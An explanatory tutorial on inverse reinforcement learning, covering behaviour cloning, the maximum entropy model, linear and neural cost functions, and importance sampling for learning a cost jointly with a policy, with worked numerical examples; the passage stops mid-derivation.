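# Inverse reinforcement learning with neural cost functions learned jointly with the policy

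## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and what makes it hard?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an expert is trying to achieve from recordings of the expert at work. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a cost, a number attached to each action in each situation, and searches for behaviour that keeps the total low. The inverse problem is to find the cost from the behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, proposed it both as a way for machines to acquire skills and as a way to find out what a natural system is optimising. It is also useful in practice because good costs are hard to write by hand, while people can easily demonstrate tasks such as walking or driving. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even pushing a peg into a hole needs a non-trivial cost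 when a camera is the only sensor.

Suppose a robot arm on wheels has to carry a cup of coffee from a kitchen counter to a table. The *state* is everything about the scene that affects what happens next, including the joint angles, the tilt of the cup, and the position of the chairs. An *action* is one command to the motors. The *dynamics* are the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state, perhaps with some randomness from the coffee sloshing. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The *cost* of a step might be high when the cup tilts or the arm brushes a chair, and the cost of a whole trip is the sum over its steps. Much of the literature uses *reward* instead, which is cost with the sign reversed; *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) calls the two mirror formulations. A *trajectory* is any sequence of states and actions. A *demonstration*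 is a trajectory recorded from the expert, in this case a person guiding the arm by hand.

### Copying the actions instead

The simplest way to use demonstrations is *behaviour cloning*, which learns a policy without learning a cost function. It fits the policy by supervised learning, with each recorded state as an input and the expert's action in that state as the label. It needs no model of the dynamics and no practice runs.

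Its weakness is that the policy's own actions determine which states come next. Suppose the arm grips the cup slightly too high. The cup now hangs at an angle that appears in no demonstration, so the policy's next command is close to a guess and takes the arm even further from the demonstrated states. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of current robotics, also uses the example of a misaligned grasp, and notes that a low error on the recorded actions does not guarantee success when the robot runs. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that, in the worst case, a policy that errs with probability ε in the expert's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, that is 10 mistakes, against 0.1 if errors did not lead to further errors. The paper's remedy, DAgger, runs the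 learned policy, collects the expert's action for each state it reaches, and retrains on the enlarged data, so the expert must remain available.

Later papers proved both better and worse bounds. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, trained the cloned policy on the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. With a deterministic expert and a single policy for all time steps, the loss in performance then grows only linearly with T, though it can still grow quadratically if the expert randomises. For continuous actions such as motor torques, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a smooth, deterministic imitator can make errors exponentially larger in T than its error on the expert's data, even in a system that damps out disturbances by itself. An imitator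 can avoid this by committing to several actions at a time, by using a policy with richer randomness, or by learning from demonstrations that spread widely enough over the states.

The same lower bound applies to inverse reinforcement learning whenever the learner never interacts with the environment, so inferring a cost is not enough by itself. The learner also has to practise using that cost. It then encounters the badly gripped cup during training, and the cost provides a score without the learner having to ask the expert. The other argument for inferring a cost is that it can in principle carry over to new dynamics, while a cloned policy is tied to the dynamics of its training data (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). If someone swaps the cup for a heavy jug, the old motor commands are wrong, but "do not spill"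 still applies.

### The maximum entropy model

To infer a cost from data, one needs an assumption about how costs produce behaviour. Strict optimality is a poor choice, because people are inconsistent and a single clumsy demonstration would contradict every sensible cost. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed instead that the expert produces a trajectory with a probability that falls exponentially with its cost:

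p(trajectory) = exp(−cost) / Z

Here Z, the *partition function*, is the sum of exp(−cost) over all possible trajectories, and it makes the probabilities add to one. Trajectories of equal cost are equally likely, and each extra unit of cost divides a trajectory's probability by about 2.7. The model gets its name because, among the many distributions over trajectories that match the expert's average behaviour, it has the highest entropy, meaning that it adds no preference beyond what the averages require. Ziebart and colleagues measured average behaviour with features fixed in advance and made the cost a weighted sum of them, but the formula works with any cost, including the output of a neural network.

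Fitting the cost means making the demonstrations probable. The negative logarithm of the formula above is cost + log Z, so the loss to minimise is

loss = (mean cost of the demonstrations) + log Z

The two terms pull against each other. The mean cost alone would have a useless solution, an ever lower cost for everything. But lowering costs everywhere increases Z, so the loss improves only when the demonstrations become cheap *relative to the alternatives*. Differentiating log Z gives minus the average, under the model's own probabilities, of the gradient of the cost. Hence

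gradient of the loss = (expert average of the cost gradient) − (model average of the cost gradient)

For example, suppose there are three possible trajectories, A, B and C, with costs 0, 1 and 2, and the expert shows A and B equally often and C never. Then Z = 1 + 0.368 + 0.135 ≈ 1.503. If each cost is a free parameter, its gradient is the expert's frequency for that trajectory minus the model's probability.

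| Trajectory | Cost | Model probability | Expert frequency | Gradient | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.665 | 0.5 | −0.165 | raises the cost |
| B | 1 | 0.245 | 0.5 | +0.255 | lowers the cost |
| C | 2 | 0.090 | 0 | −0.090 | raises the cost |

In the row for A, the cost goes up even though the expert chooses A half the time, because the model already gives A too high a probability. One step of size 1 moves the costs to 0.165, 0.745 and 2.090 and the probabilities to about 0.586, 0.328 and 0.086, and the loss falls from 0.908 to 0.824. Further steps bring A and B to the same cost. The cost of C rises without limit, because its gradient is minus C's probability, which never quite reaches zero. Meanwhile, the loss approaches log 2 ≈ 0.693. If only the likelihood constrains it, a flexible cost can grow very large on behaviour that the expert never shows.

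Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on taxi trips around Pittsburgh, using 22 road features. From about 13,000 recorded trips, they discarded roughly 30% as too short, too cyclic or too noisy, trained on a fifth of the rest and held out the other 7,403 for testing. The model did somewhat better than the alternatives. Its most likely route matched at least 90% of the driver's actual route on 53.0% of held-out trips, compared with 43.1% for a predictor that picked the fastest route and at most 50.8% for a model that assigned probabilities to individual actions rather than to whole routes. A known weakness of the model is that its probabilities depend on which alternatives are counted. *LESS is More* (2020) illustrates this with two equally good ways to a goal, left and right, each with probability one half. Adding two near-copies of the right-hand route lowers the probability of going left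 to a quarter, even though the choice is essentially the same.

### Judging a cost seems to require solving a control problem

With three trajectories, Z is a short sum. But if the arm has ten possible commands at each of 50 steps, there are 10⁵⁰ command sequences, too many to list. We can instead compute Z by working backwards from the end of the task, one state at a time, using a quantity that recurs throughout inverse reinforcement learning.

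The *soft Q-function*, Q(s, a), is the expected future reward plus policy entropy after taking action a in state s. "Soft" refers to the entropy, a bonus for keeping several actions in play. Write γ for the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the weight of later steps, and V(s) for the soft value of a state. The definitions are

Q(s, a) = −cost(s, a) + γ · (expected V of the next state)

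V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over the actions a

and the policy takes action a with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). If two actions have soft Q-values of 2 and 1, the soft value is about 2.31, a little above the better of them, and the policy picks that action 73% of the time. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that repeated application of these equations shrinks the error by at least a factor of γ per sweep; at γ = 0.99, a guaranteed tenfold improvement takes about 230 sweeps over every state. Kang also shows that econometricians had been using the same model under another name, *dynamic discrete choice*, in which people maximise strictly but feel random private shocks to their preferences. With suitably scaled shocks, no record of states and actions can tell the two accounts apart.

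Gleave and Toyer show that log Z equals the soft value of the starting state when the dynamics are deterministic and there is no discounting. Computing the likelihood of a cost is therefore the same calculation as finding the best (entropy-seeking) policy for that cost.

The gradient depends on the learner's policy only through its *occupancy measure*, which records how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with later steps discounted. At γ = 0.9, the first step counts for 0.1, the next for 0.09, then 0.081, and the weights sum to one. The expected total cost of any policy is, up to a constant factor, its occupancy measure multiplied by the cost and summed over all pairs, so averages over whole trajectories can be computed as averages over single steps. Gradient descent on the loss lowers the cost of pairs that the expert visits more often than the learner does, and raises the cost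 of pairs that the learner visits more often. When the two occupancy measures agree, the gradient is zero and learning stops, regardless of the current cost function.

All this is feasible on a road map. Ziebart and colleagues had over 300,000 road segments as states and knew the dynamics exactly, though they still restricted the sum to a smaller class of reasonable routes for speed. For a robot arm, dividing ten continuous quantities into 20 bins each gives about 10¹³ states, too many to list in a table, and the learner isn't given the dynamics. It must find the policy by trial and error, which Gleave and Toyer call extremely expensive, and every update of the cost makes that policy out of date. This creates a *nested loop*, with a whole reinforcement learning problem inside each step of cost learning. *Joint training* instead alternates small updates of the cost with small updates of the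 policy, so the policy is always somewhat out of date.

### When the dynamics are random

The formula exp(−cost)/Z assumes that the expert picks the whole trajectory. With random dynamics, the expert picks only the actions, and the states that follow depend partly on chance. Ziebart and colleagues handled this by multiplying in the probability of each transition, assuming that randomness has little effect on behaviour.

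Gleave and Toyer give an example where that fails. A safe path always reaches the goal, while a shortcut reaches it half the time and otherwise ends in disaster. The goal has a reward of 1 and the disaster −100, with no discounting. The patched formula puts about two thirds of the probability on the safe path, one third on the lucky shortcut, and practically none on the disaster. In effect, it treats the lucky outcome as something the expert can choose, with only log 2 subtracted from the reward. No policy can produce these probabilities, because the shortcut ends in disaster half the time it is taken.

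The *causal* form fixes this problem by counting only the entropy of the action choices, given what the expert knows at the time. The soft Q-function uses this form because its definition includes the expectation over the next state. The shortcut then has a value of −49.5, and the policy takes it with a probability of about 10⁻²². The two forms are equivalent when the dynamics are deterministic. The gradient is still the expert average minus the model average, with the model average taken under the soft-optimal policy, for both linear and nonlinear costs. Many neural methods nevertheless start from the simpler trajectory form, so their derivations are valid only when the dynamics are deterministic.

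### Many costs explain the same behaviour

Even if the optimisation works perfectly, the cost it returns may not be the expert's. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy. In the extreme case, the cost is zero everywhere, so every policy is optimal and so is every demonstration. The maximum entropy model rules out this case because zero cost makes all trajectories equally likely. In the three-trajectory example, that gives a loss of log 3 ≈ 1.099, which is worse than the starting loss of 0.908. Other ambiguities remain, since costs of 10, 11 and 12, for example, give exactly the same probabilities as 0, 1 and 2.

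A subtler family comes from charges that cancel. Charge the coffee robot 5 units for entering a patch of floor and refund 5 when it leaves, and every trip that starts and ends outside the patch costs what it did before. In general, one can attach any number Φ(s) to each state and replace the cost by

cost(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ · (expected Φ of the next state)

This *shaping* lowers the soft Q-value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s). The policy depends only on the differences between the Q-values of actions, so it does not change. This is harmless as long as the dynamics stay the same. Costs that differ in situations the demonstrations never cover are more harmful. If every demonstration was recorded on a dry floor, the data do not determine the cost of crossing a wet one, and a robot trained on a wrong guess will behave badly when the floor is wet.

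More data of the same kind does not solve this problem, because the reward is not identifiable even from perfect information about optimal behaviour (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021). Villin and colleagues add that the part of the reward that demonstrations do determine is specific to the environment they come from, so a cost that reproduces the expert's behaviour exactly in one kitchen can fail in another.

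## What does a neural network add to a weighted sum of features?

Until about 2015, most inverse reinforcement learning used a *linear-feature cost*. An engineer chooses k measurements of the scene, called features, and the learner sets only the weight on each:

cost(s) = w₁·f₁(s) + w₂·f₂(s) + … + wₖ·fₖ(s)

For the coffee robot, the features might be the tilt of the cup, the speed of the arm and the closeness of the nearest chair. A linear cost comes with one guarantee about how well the learner performs and another about the optimisation. Both depend on the cost being linear in the weights, so a neural network weakens them, but it can represent costs that no weighted sum of the given features can.

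### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved the guarantee about performance. They described a policy by its *feature expectations*, the discounted total of each feature that the policy accumulates on an average run. If these totals form the vector μ, the expected cost of the policy is w·μ, meaning each total times its weight, added up. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same expected cost, whatever the weights are. If the totals differ a little, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the difference in cost:

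|w·μ(learner) − w·μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(learner) − μ(expert)‖

where ‖ ‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. Suppose the expert accumulates 2.0 units of tilt and 1.0 of closeness to chairs, while the learner accumulates 2.3 and 1.4. The two vectors are 0.5 apart, so under any weights of length at most 1 the expected costs differ by at most 0.5. (Weights of 0.6 and 0.8 give exactly that difference.) The learner can thus perform as well as the expert without knowing which weights the expert has, and Abbeel and Ng did not claim that their method finds them.

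Their algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and looks for the weights under which the expert beats it by the widest margin. A reinforcement learning routine finds the best policy for those weights and adds it to a list. The next weights have to separate the expert from every policy on the list. This repeats until no weights of length 1 give the expert an advantage larger than a tolerance ε over all the listed policies. Finding the weights is the same calculation as training a support vector machine, a standard classifier, with the expert on one side and the learner's policies on the other. When the search stops, some mixture of the listed policies has feature expectations within ε of the expert's. Running the mixture means drawing a policy from the list at random at the start of each trip.

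The number of demonstrations required by the proof grows slightly faster than the number of features, and it is a conservative estimate. With 15 features, a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible return and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 19,000 demonstrations. On a simulated highway, Abbeel and Ng used 15 features and a single two-minute recording for each of five driving styles. One style avoided collisions and favoured the right lane, and another hit as many cars as possible. After 30 rounds, they picked a policy for each style by inspection. The learned reward for a collision was −0.077 for the careful driver and +0.234 for the reckless one. The imitations were recognisable but not exact. For example, the reckless driver spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, while the learned policy spent 32% there.

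All this assumes that the true cost is a weighted sum of the features. If it isn't, the guarantee loosens in proportion to the best weighted sum's largest error in any state. Abbeel and Ng pointed out that a separate feature for every state and action would make any cost linear, but then nothing learned in one state carries over to another. They left nonlinear costs as an open problem.

### Choosing among the weights

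Many different weights can make the expert's route the best one. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, narrowed the choice by requiring the expert's route to be cheaper than every alternative by a margin that grows with how different the alternative is. If the expert's route costs 10, a route that enters two cells the expert avoided should cost at least 12, and a route that enters 15 such cells at least 25. The loss measures how badly the current weights break this rule:

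loss(w) = cost of the expert's route − min over routes (cost − mismatch) + (λ/2)·‖w‖²

where the mismatch is the number of cells off the expert's route and λ sets a penalty on large weights. The minimum looks like a search over every possible route, but an ordinary route planner can do it. The method subtracts the mismatch from the cost map, which makes unfamiliar cells look cheaper than they are, and runs the planner on the altered map. If the planner returns some other route, the update raises the weights of features that are more common on that route and lowers the weights of features more common on the expert's. From one example path along a road in a satellite image, the learned cost led the planner along roads in a different region. From one example path that stayed under cover, it led the planner through the trees.

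Margin methods work less well when the expert is inconsistent. Ziebart and colleagues objected that there may be no weights that make the demonstrations both optimal and clearly better than every alternative, which happens whenever people drive imperfectly. In their taxi test, maximum margin planning closely predicted 46.6% of held-out trips, and the maximum entropy model closely predicted 53.0%. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still calls margin methods highly effective when a single reward is clearly better than the alternatives.

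When the cost is linear, its gradient with respect to the weights is the feature vector, so the maximum entropy gradient from the previous section becomes the expert's average features minus the model's average features. When this difference is zero, the feature expectations match and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies. The maximum entropy model also returns a single stochastic policy, whereas Abbeel and Ng's method needs a list of policies and draws one at random.

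### Why a linear cost has no false optima

With a linear cost, the maximum entropy loss is

loss(w) = w·(expert's average features) + log Σ exp(−w·f), summed over trajectories

where f now stands for the feature totals of a trajectory. The part that contains the expert's average is a straight line in w, so all the curvature comes from the logarithm. With one feature, the second derivative of the logarithm is the variance of that feature under the model. With several features, it is their covariance matrix. Neither can be negative in any direction, so the loss never curves downwards, which is the same as saying that the log-likelihood is concave. Any point where the gradient is zero is then a global optimum.

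If the three trajectories A, B and C from before have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a weight of 1 reproduces their old costs. The expert shows A and B equally often, so its average feature value is 0.5. The model's average is 0.425 at a weight of 1 and rises as the weight falls. It reaches 0.5 at a weight of about 0.834, which is the only optimum.

| | Expert | Best linear cost | Free costs, in the limit |
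|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.5 | 0.616 | 0.5 |
| Probability of B | 0.5 | 0.268 | 0.5 |
| Probability of C | 0 | 0.116 | 0 |
| Average feature | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss | – | 0.901 | 0.693 |

The linear method found the global optimum and matched the expert's average exactly, yet it predicts A more than twice as often as B, because a single weight on one feature can't give A and B the same low cost and C a high cost.

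Ziebart and colleagues noted that when the dynamics are random, the full likelihood in their trajectory form is not concave. The causal form avoids this problem. Gleave and Toyer derive its loss as the maximum, over all policies, of an expression that is linear in the weights for each policy, and a maximum of linear functions is always convex.

A network can lose this property even when the cost it computes is linear in the features. Replacing the weight w in the example with a product u·v gives a two-layer network with one unit per layer and no nonlinearity. The gradient for u contains a factor of v, and the gradient for v contains a factor of u, so at u = v = 0 both are zero and learning stops. The cost is then zero everywhere and the loss stays at 1.099, although the network could reach 0.901. The loss is still convex in the costs, but the costs are no longer linear in the parameters.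 Random starting weights make it easy to avoid this point, but they don't guarantee that training will avoid the other points where it can get stuck.

### Learning the features

Before anyone trained a deep network on this loss, researchers tried several ways to get nonlinear costs from the linear method. In *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues kept maximum margin planning but added features during training. In each round, the planner finds its best route under the current costs, again with the mismatch subtracted. A simple classifier then learns to tell the cells on that route from the cells on the expert's route. Its output, computed for every cell of every map, becomes a new feature, and the next round refits the weights.

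One test of this method used paths that people had drawn on aerial photographs. The only inputs were the greyscale image, five blurred copies of it and a constant. The best linear cost was high almost everywhere, so the planner went nearly straight from start to goal. With boosting, the first new feature mostly detected roads, and the learned routes came much closer to the human ones. On a large off-road robot, a few rounds of boosting on 301 examples from an experienced operator produced lower average loss than a cost function that engineers had tuned over weeks of field tests.

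*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) builds features from logical conjunctions, such as "in the right lane *and* driving fast". A weighted sum with one term for the lane and one for the speed cannot describe a driver who speeds freely in the other lanes but slows down in the right one, because going faster changes the cost by the same amount in every lane. In the paper's highway simulator, the expert's average speed was 2.41, and the policy from learned conjunctions averaged 2.31. Maximum margin planning, which is linear, averaged only 1.07, hardly above the lowest speed, and mispredicted 27.0% of the expert's actions, compared with 22.9% for the conjunctions and 42.7% for a random policy. The boosted version did no better, at 27.2%, because it could not discard the many irrelevant features in this task. *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature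 Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim) later inferred the conjunctions with a Bayesian model.

A Gaussian process replaces the weighted sum of features with interpolation between states. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popović and Koltun chose a set of reference states and learned a reward for each. The reward of any other state is interpolated from these, and the reference states with the most similar features count most. A function called the kernel measures similarity, and the method also learns how much each feature should count in it. This makes good use of scarce data if states with similar features have similar rewards. But every optimisation step inverts a matrix with one row per reference state, so doubling the number of reference states makes the inversion take about eight times as long. The likelihood also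 has local optima, and the researchers sometimes had to restart from random points to find a good one.

### Sending the difference in visits back through a network

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put a neural network in place of the weighted sum and left the maximum entropy loss as it was, apart from a standard penalty on large network weights. They worked with rewards. Each update has five steps:

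1. The network computes a reward for every state from the features of that state.
2. Soft value iteration, the backward calculation of soft Q-values, turns the rewards and the known dynamics into a policy.
3. Starting from the initial state, the algorithm pushes probability forward through the policy and the dynamics, one time step after another, and adds up the expected number of visits to each state.
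4. It subtracts these expected visits from the expert's average visits, which leaves one number per state.
5. Backpropagation, the usual method for computing gradients in a network, turns those numbers into a change for every parameter.

Suppose the coffee robot must pass through either the left or the right gap between chairs, and the network currently gives the left gap a reward of −1 and the right gap −2. The soft policy goes left 73% of the time and right 27%. If the expert went right in nine demonstrations out of ten, the differences in visits are 0.10 − 0.73 = −0.63 for the left gap and 0.90 − 0.27 = +0.63 for the right. These differences serve the same role as prediction errors in supervised learning. The update lowers the left gap's reward and raises the right gap's. Because all states share parameters, it also changes the reward of every other gap that resembles either of them.

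Written as a formula, with θ for the parameters, the direction of the update is

Σ over states s of (expert visits to s − expected visits to s) · ∂reward(s)/∂θ

The linear method is a network with one layer, one output and no constant term. In that case, ∂reward(s)/∂θ is the feature vector f(s), so the sum becomes the expert's feature totals minus the learner's. Adding layers changes ∂reward(s)/∂θ but not the difference in visits.

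A deep network still ends in a weighted sum, usually of the values in its last hidden layer. If we ignore the penalty on large weights, the expert and the learner have the same average values in that layer when the gradient is zero. Abbeel and Ng's bound therefore holds for any true reward that is a weighted sum of the *learned* features, but the expert's reward may not be one. Gleave and Toyer note that with a nonlinear reward, the method is still maximum likelihood estimation but is no longer the highest-entropy way of matching a fixed list of features. They add that it appears to work well in practice.

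Wulfmeier and colleagues used *fully convolutional* networks, which slide the same small filters over the whole map and output a reward map of the same size. With filters one cell wide, each cell's reward depends only on its own features. The time needed to compute a new state's reward does not depend on the number of training demonstrations, whereas a Gaussian process slows down as its reference set grows.

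### Two tests with a known reward

Wulfmeier and colleagues tested a network with two hidden layers on artificial maps with known rewards. They found the best policy for the learned reward and measured how much less true reward it earned than the optimal policy, both on the training map and on new random maps. The demonstrator took random actions 30% of the time and otherwise followed the optimal policy.

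*Objectworld*, which Levine and colleagues had introduced with the Gaussian process, is a 32 by 32 grid with coloured objects scattered over it. A cell's reward is positive if it lies within three cells of an object of colour 1 and within two cells of an object of colour 2, negative if it is near colour 1 only, and zero otherwise. The features give the distance to the nearest object of each colour, and whether being close to colour 1 is good or bad depends on the distance to colour 2. Levine and colleagues found that 16 example paths of eight steps were enough for the Gaussian process to perform as well as the true reward, though their version put the 30% randomness into the movements instead of the demonstrator's choices.

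In tests by Wulfmeier and colleagues, the linear method captured this reward poorly. The network matched the Gaussian process but needed more demonstrations, as expected given its weaker assumption. Reward in Objectworld is the same across wide regions of feature space, so interpolation between similar states is usually right, but the network has to learn that regularity from data. It also overfitted slightly more when the researchers added irrelevant colours.

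*Binaryworld* is designed to remove this regularity. Every cell is randomly blue or red, and the features of a cell are the nine colours in the 3 by 3 block around it. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise.

No weighted sum can express this rule. Take all the blocks with n blue cells. Each position is blue in n/9 of them, so whatever the weights, the average reward that a linear formula gives to these blocks changes by the same amount each time n goes up by one. The true reward goes from zero to positive to negative and back to zero. If the rewards are +1 and −1, the straight line with the smallest average squared error over random blocks looks like this:

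| Blue cells | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Best linear fit | +0.49 | +0.16 | +0.05 | −0.05 | −0.16 | −0.49 |

The line accounts for about 5% of the variation in reward and gives its highest value to an all-red block, whose true reward is zero. Even a line chosen to keep the largest error small is off by 0.9 somewhere, so the guarantee for nearly linear rewards is of no practical use here. More demonstrations cannot help, because this is the best linear fit even when every reward is known.

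For a network, the rule is easy to represent. Write relu(x) for x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, the commonest nonlinearity in neural networks. With n for the number of blue cells,

reward = relu(n − 3) − 3·relu(n − 4) + 3·relu(n − 5) − relu(n − 6)

gives 0, +1, −1 and 0 for n = 3, 4, 5 and 6, and zero everywhere else. That takes four hidden units, each of which adds up the same nine inputs.

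Unlike the linear method, the Gaussian process can represent the rule, but it assumes that similar blocks have similar rewards, which is wrong here. If one cell changes colour in a block with four blue cells, five of the nine possible results have five blue cells and the opposite reward, and the other four have three blue cells and no reward. So none of the most similar blocks has the same reward, while another block with four blue cells can differ in as many as eight positions. The interpolated reward was too smooth and was inaccurate for blocks that the demonstrations had not covered. To do well, the Gaussian process needs examples of nearly all 512 possible blocks. Choi and Kim's conjunctions also did badly, because each conjunction picks out particular cells and the rule depends only on how many are blue. The network recovered the reward map with high accuracy from 128 demonstrations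 and clearly outperformed the other methods on both the training maps and the new ones.

Wulfmeier and colleagues then replaced the prepared features with an input that described only what was in each cell, so a five-layer network with 3 by 3 filters in its first two layers had to work out the distances and neighbourhoods itself. It again needed more demonstrations, but approached the performance of the version with ideal features. It could not have done better than that version, because the researchers had calculated the true reward from those features.

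Both benchmarks favour nonlinear costs by design. Levine and colleagues said they chose their experiments to be hard for linear methods and would expect a linear method to do about as well where good features are already known. The results show that a network can learn feature interactions that nobody specified, but they give little evidence of how often real tasks contain interactions as extreme as Binaryworld's.

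### A control problem inside every update

Steps 2 and 3 of the algorithm are the same for a network as for a weighted sum. Both need the probability of every transition, and both go through every state. On a 32 by 32 grid with five actions, this takes little compute, since one sweep of value iteration updates 5,120 soft Q-values. *Watch This* (2016) applied the procedure to path planning in urban environments, where a map again provides the states. The robot arm has unknown dynamics and a far larger state space, so a sweep over states can't produce the policy in step 2 or the expected visits in step 3. Training is also still a nested loop, because the algorithm runs value iteration to convergence before every gradient step on the network.

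## How can the cost and the policy be learned at the same time?

A robot arm cannot visit all its states, but it can run its current policy and record what happens. Joint training uses these recordings both to improve the policy under the current cost and to estimate the partition function Z, which the next cost update requires. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) used this idea to train neural costs on a real arm with unknown dynamics.

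### Estimating Z from samples

Suppose that some policy, the *sampler*, produces trajectory τ with probability q(τ). Multiplying and dividing every term of Z by q(τ) turns the sum into an average:

Z = Σ q(τ) · [exp(−cost(τ)) / q(τ)] = average of exp(−cost(τ)) / q(τ) under the sampler

So the learner can run the sampler M times and average the ratio. This is *importance sampling*, and the ratio w = exp(−cost)/q is the *importance weight* of a trajectory. Trajectories that the sampler rarely picks count for more when they do turn up. The loss becomes

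loss ≈ (mean cost of the demonstrations) + log [(1/M) · Σ w]

The three trajectories A, B and C with costs 0, 1 and 2 have Z ≈ 1.503. Here are the weights for a sampler that strongly prefers A, and for the ideal sampler:

| Trajectory | exp(−cost) | Biased sampler | Weight | Ideal sampler | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.000 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 0.665 | 1.503 |
| B | 0.368 | 0.09 | 4.09 | 0.245 | 1.503 |
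| C | 0.135 | 0.01 | 13.53 | 0.090 | 1.503 |

Under the biased sampler the average weight is 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.09 × 4.09 + 0.01 × 13.53 ≈ 1.503, which is correct, but single batches can be far off. About 35% of batches of ten contain only A, which gives an estimate of 1.11. A batch of nine As and one C gives 2.35. With the ideal sampler, a single trajectory is enough. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, adds that the sampler must give every trajectory a nonzero probability. If it never produced C, the estimate would settle at 1.368 however many samples the learner took.

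The gradient uses the same weights:

gradient ≈ (mean cost gradient of the demonstrations) − Σ (w / total weight) · (cost gradient of the sample)

Suppose 100 runs of the biased sampler give 90 As, nine Bs and one C. The weights add up to 100 for A, 36.8 for B and 13.5 for C, so their shares of the total are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. These shares equal the model's probabilities, so the gradient is the same as in the earlier full calculation. For a neural cost, backpropagation sends 1/N through the network for each of the N demonstrations and, for each sample, minus that sample's share of the total weight.

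None of this requires knowing the dynamics. The probability of a trajectory is a product of action probabilities, which the policy supplies, and transition probabilities, which are unknown. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) note in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* that the transition probabilities do not depend on the cost's parameters and cancel in all likelihood ratios. That leaves exp(−cost) divided by the product of the action probabilities. The method still makes the trajectory form's mistake about random dynamics, treating a lucky shortcut as something the expert can choose. The paper also proves that the method is equivalent to a form of adversarial training.

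That product can be extremely small. A thousand actions with a probability of one tenth each give 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. *rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same estimator to language models and avoids this rounding by adding up logarithms and converting them to shares only at the end.

### Samplers that stay fixed

Importance sampling was first used in this field with linear costs. In *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011) looked for the trajectory distribution closest to that of a baseline policy, while matching the expert's average features to within a tolerance. The solution is the maximum entropy formula multiplied by the baseline's probability of each trajectory, so a uniform baseline gives the ordinary maximum entropy model. They sampled trajectories from an arbitrary policy chosen in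 advance and used importance weights to correct for that choice. Because the reward was linear, the problem still had a single optimum.

On a 50 by 50 grid with unreliable movements, this method found a reward similar to the true one from ten demonstrations and ten random trajectories. Another method, which first estimated the dynamics from random trajectories and then ran the standard maximum entropy method, failed to learn that the goal was valuable. Boularias and colleagues also tried ball-in-a-cup, a toy in which the player swings a ball on a string into a cup. With ten recorded human attempts and 1,000 sampled trajectories, the learned reward led to policies that caught the ball every time. However, the method was given 290 features, and one of the underlying measurements was whether the ball was in the cup.

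Two related methods use *path integrals*, which express the optimal distribution over trajectories directly in terms of their costs. Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2011), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals*, sampled 50 trajectories around one demonstration and fitted the weights of six features in a simulated point-mass task. They then computed the best trajectory for the fitted cost, added it to the samples and fitted again. This already adapts the samples to the cost, but every round requires solving a control problem with known dynamics. Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation*, applied the path-integral approach to robot manipulation, sampling trajectories near the demonstrations.

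Both path-integral methods left out the division by q and weighted each sample by exp(−cost) alone. In the batch of 90 As, nine Bs and one C, this gives A a share of 0.963 instead of 0.665, because the share reflects both A's low cost and how often the sampler picks it. The learner then raises A's cost far too much.

Even with correct weights, a fixed sampler is of little use for a long task. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, proved that under fairly general conditions an accurate estimate takes about exp(D) samples. D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of the target distribution p from the sampler q, which is the average of log(p/q) under p and is zero when the two agree. In a task of 100 steps, a divergence of 0.1 per step adds up to 10, and exp(10) is about 22,000 trajectories. At 0.2 per step, the figure is about 485 million. A real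 robot arm can perhaps manage 100 runs, enough for a total divergence of about 4.6. According to the review *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021), a badly fitting sampler produces a heavy tail of very large weights. One remedy is to cap the weights, which biases the estimate, and another is to adapt the sampler.

### The best sampler is the policy being trained

The ideal sampler in the table has q = exp(−cost)/Z, so that every weight equals Z. This is also how the maximum entropy model says an expert with the current cost would behave. To get close to it, the learner can minimise the divergence of q from this target, which works out as

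divergence = (average cost under q) − (entropy of q) + log Z

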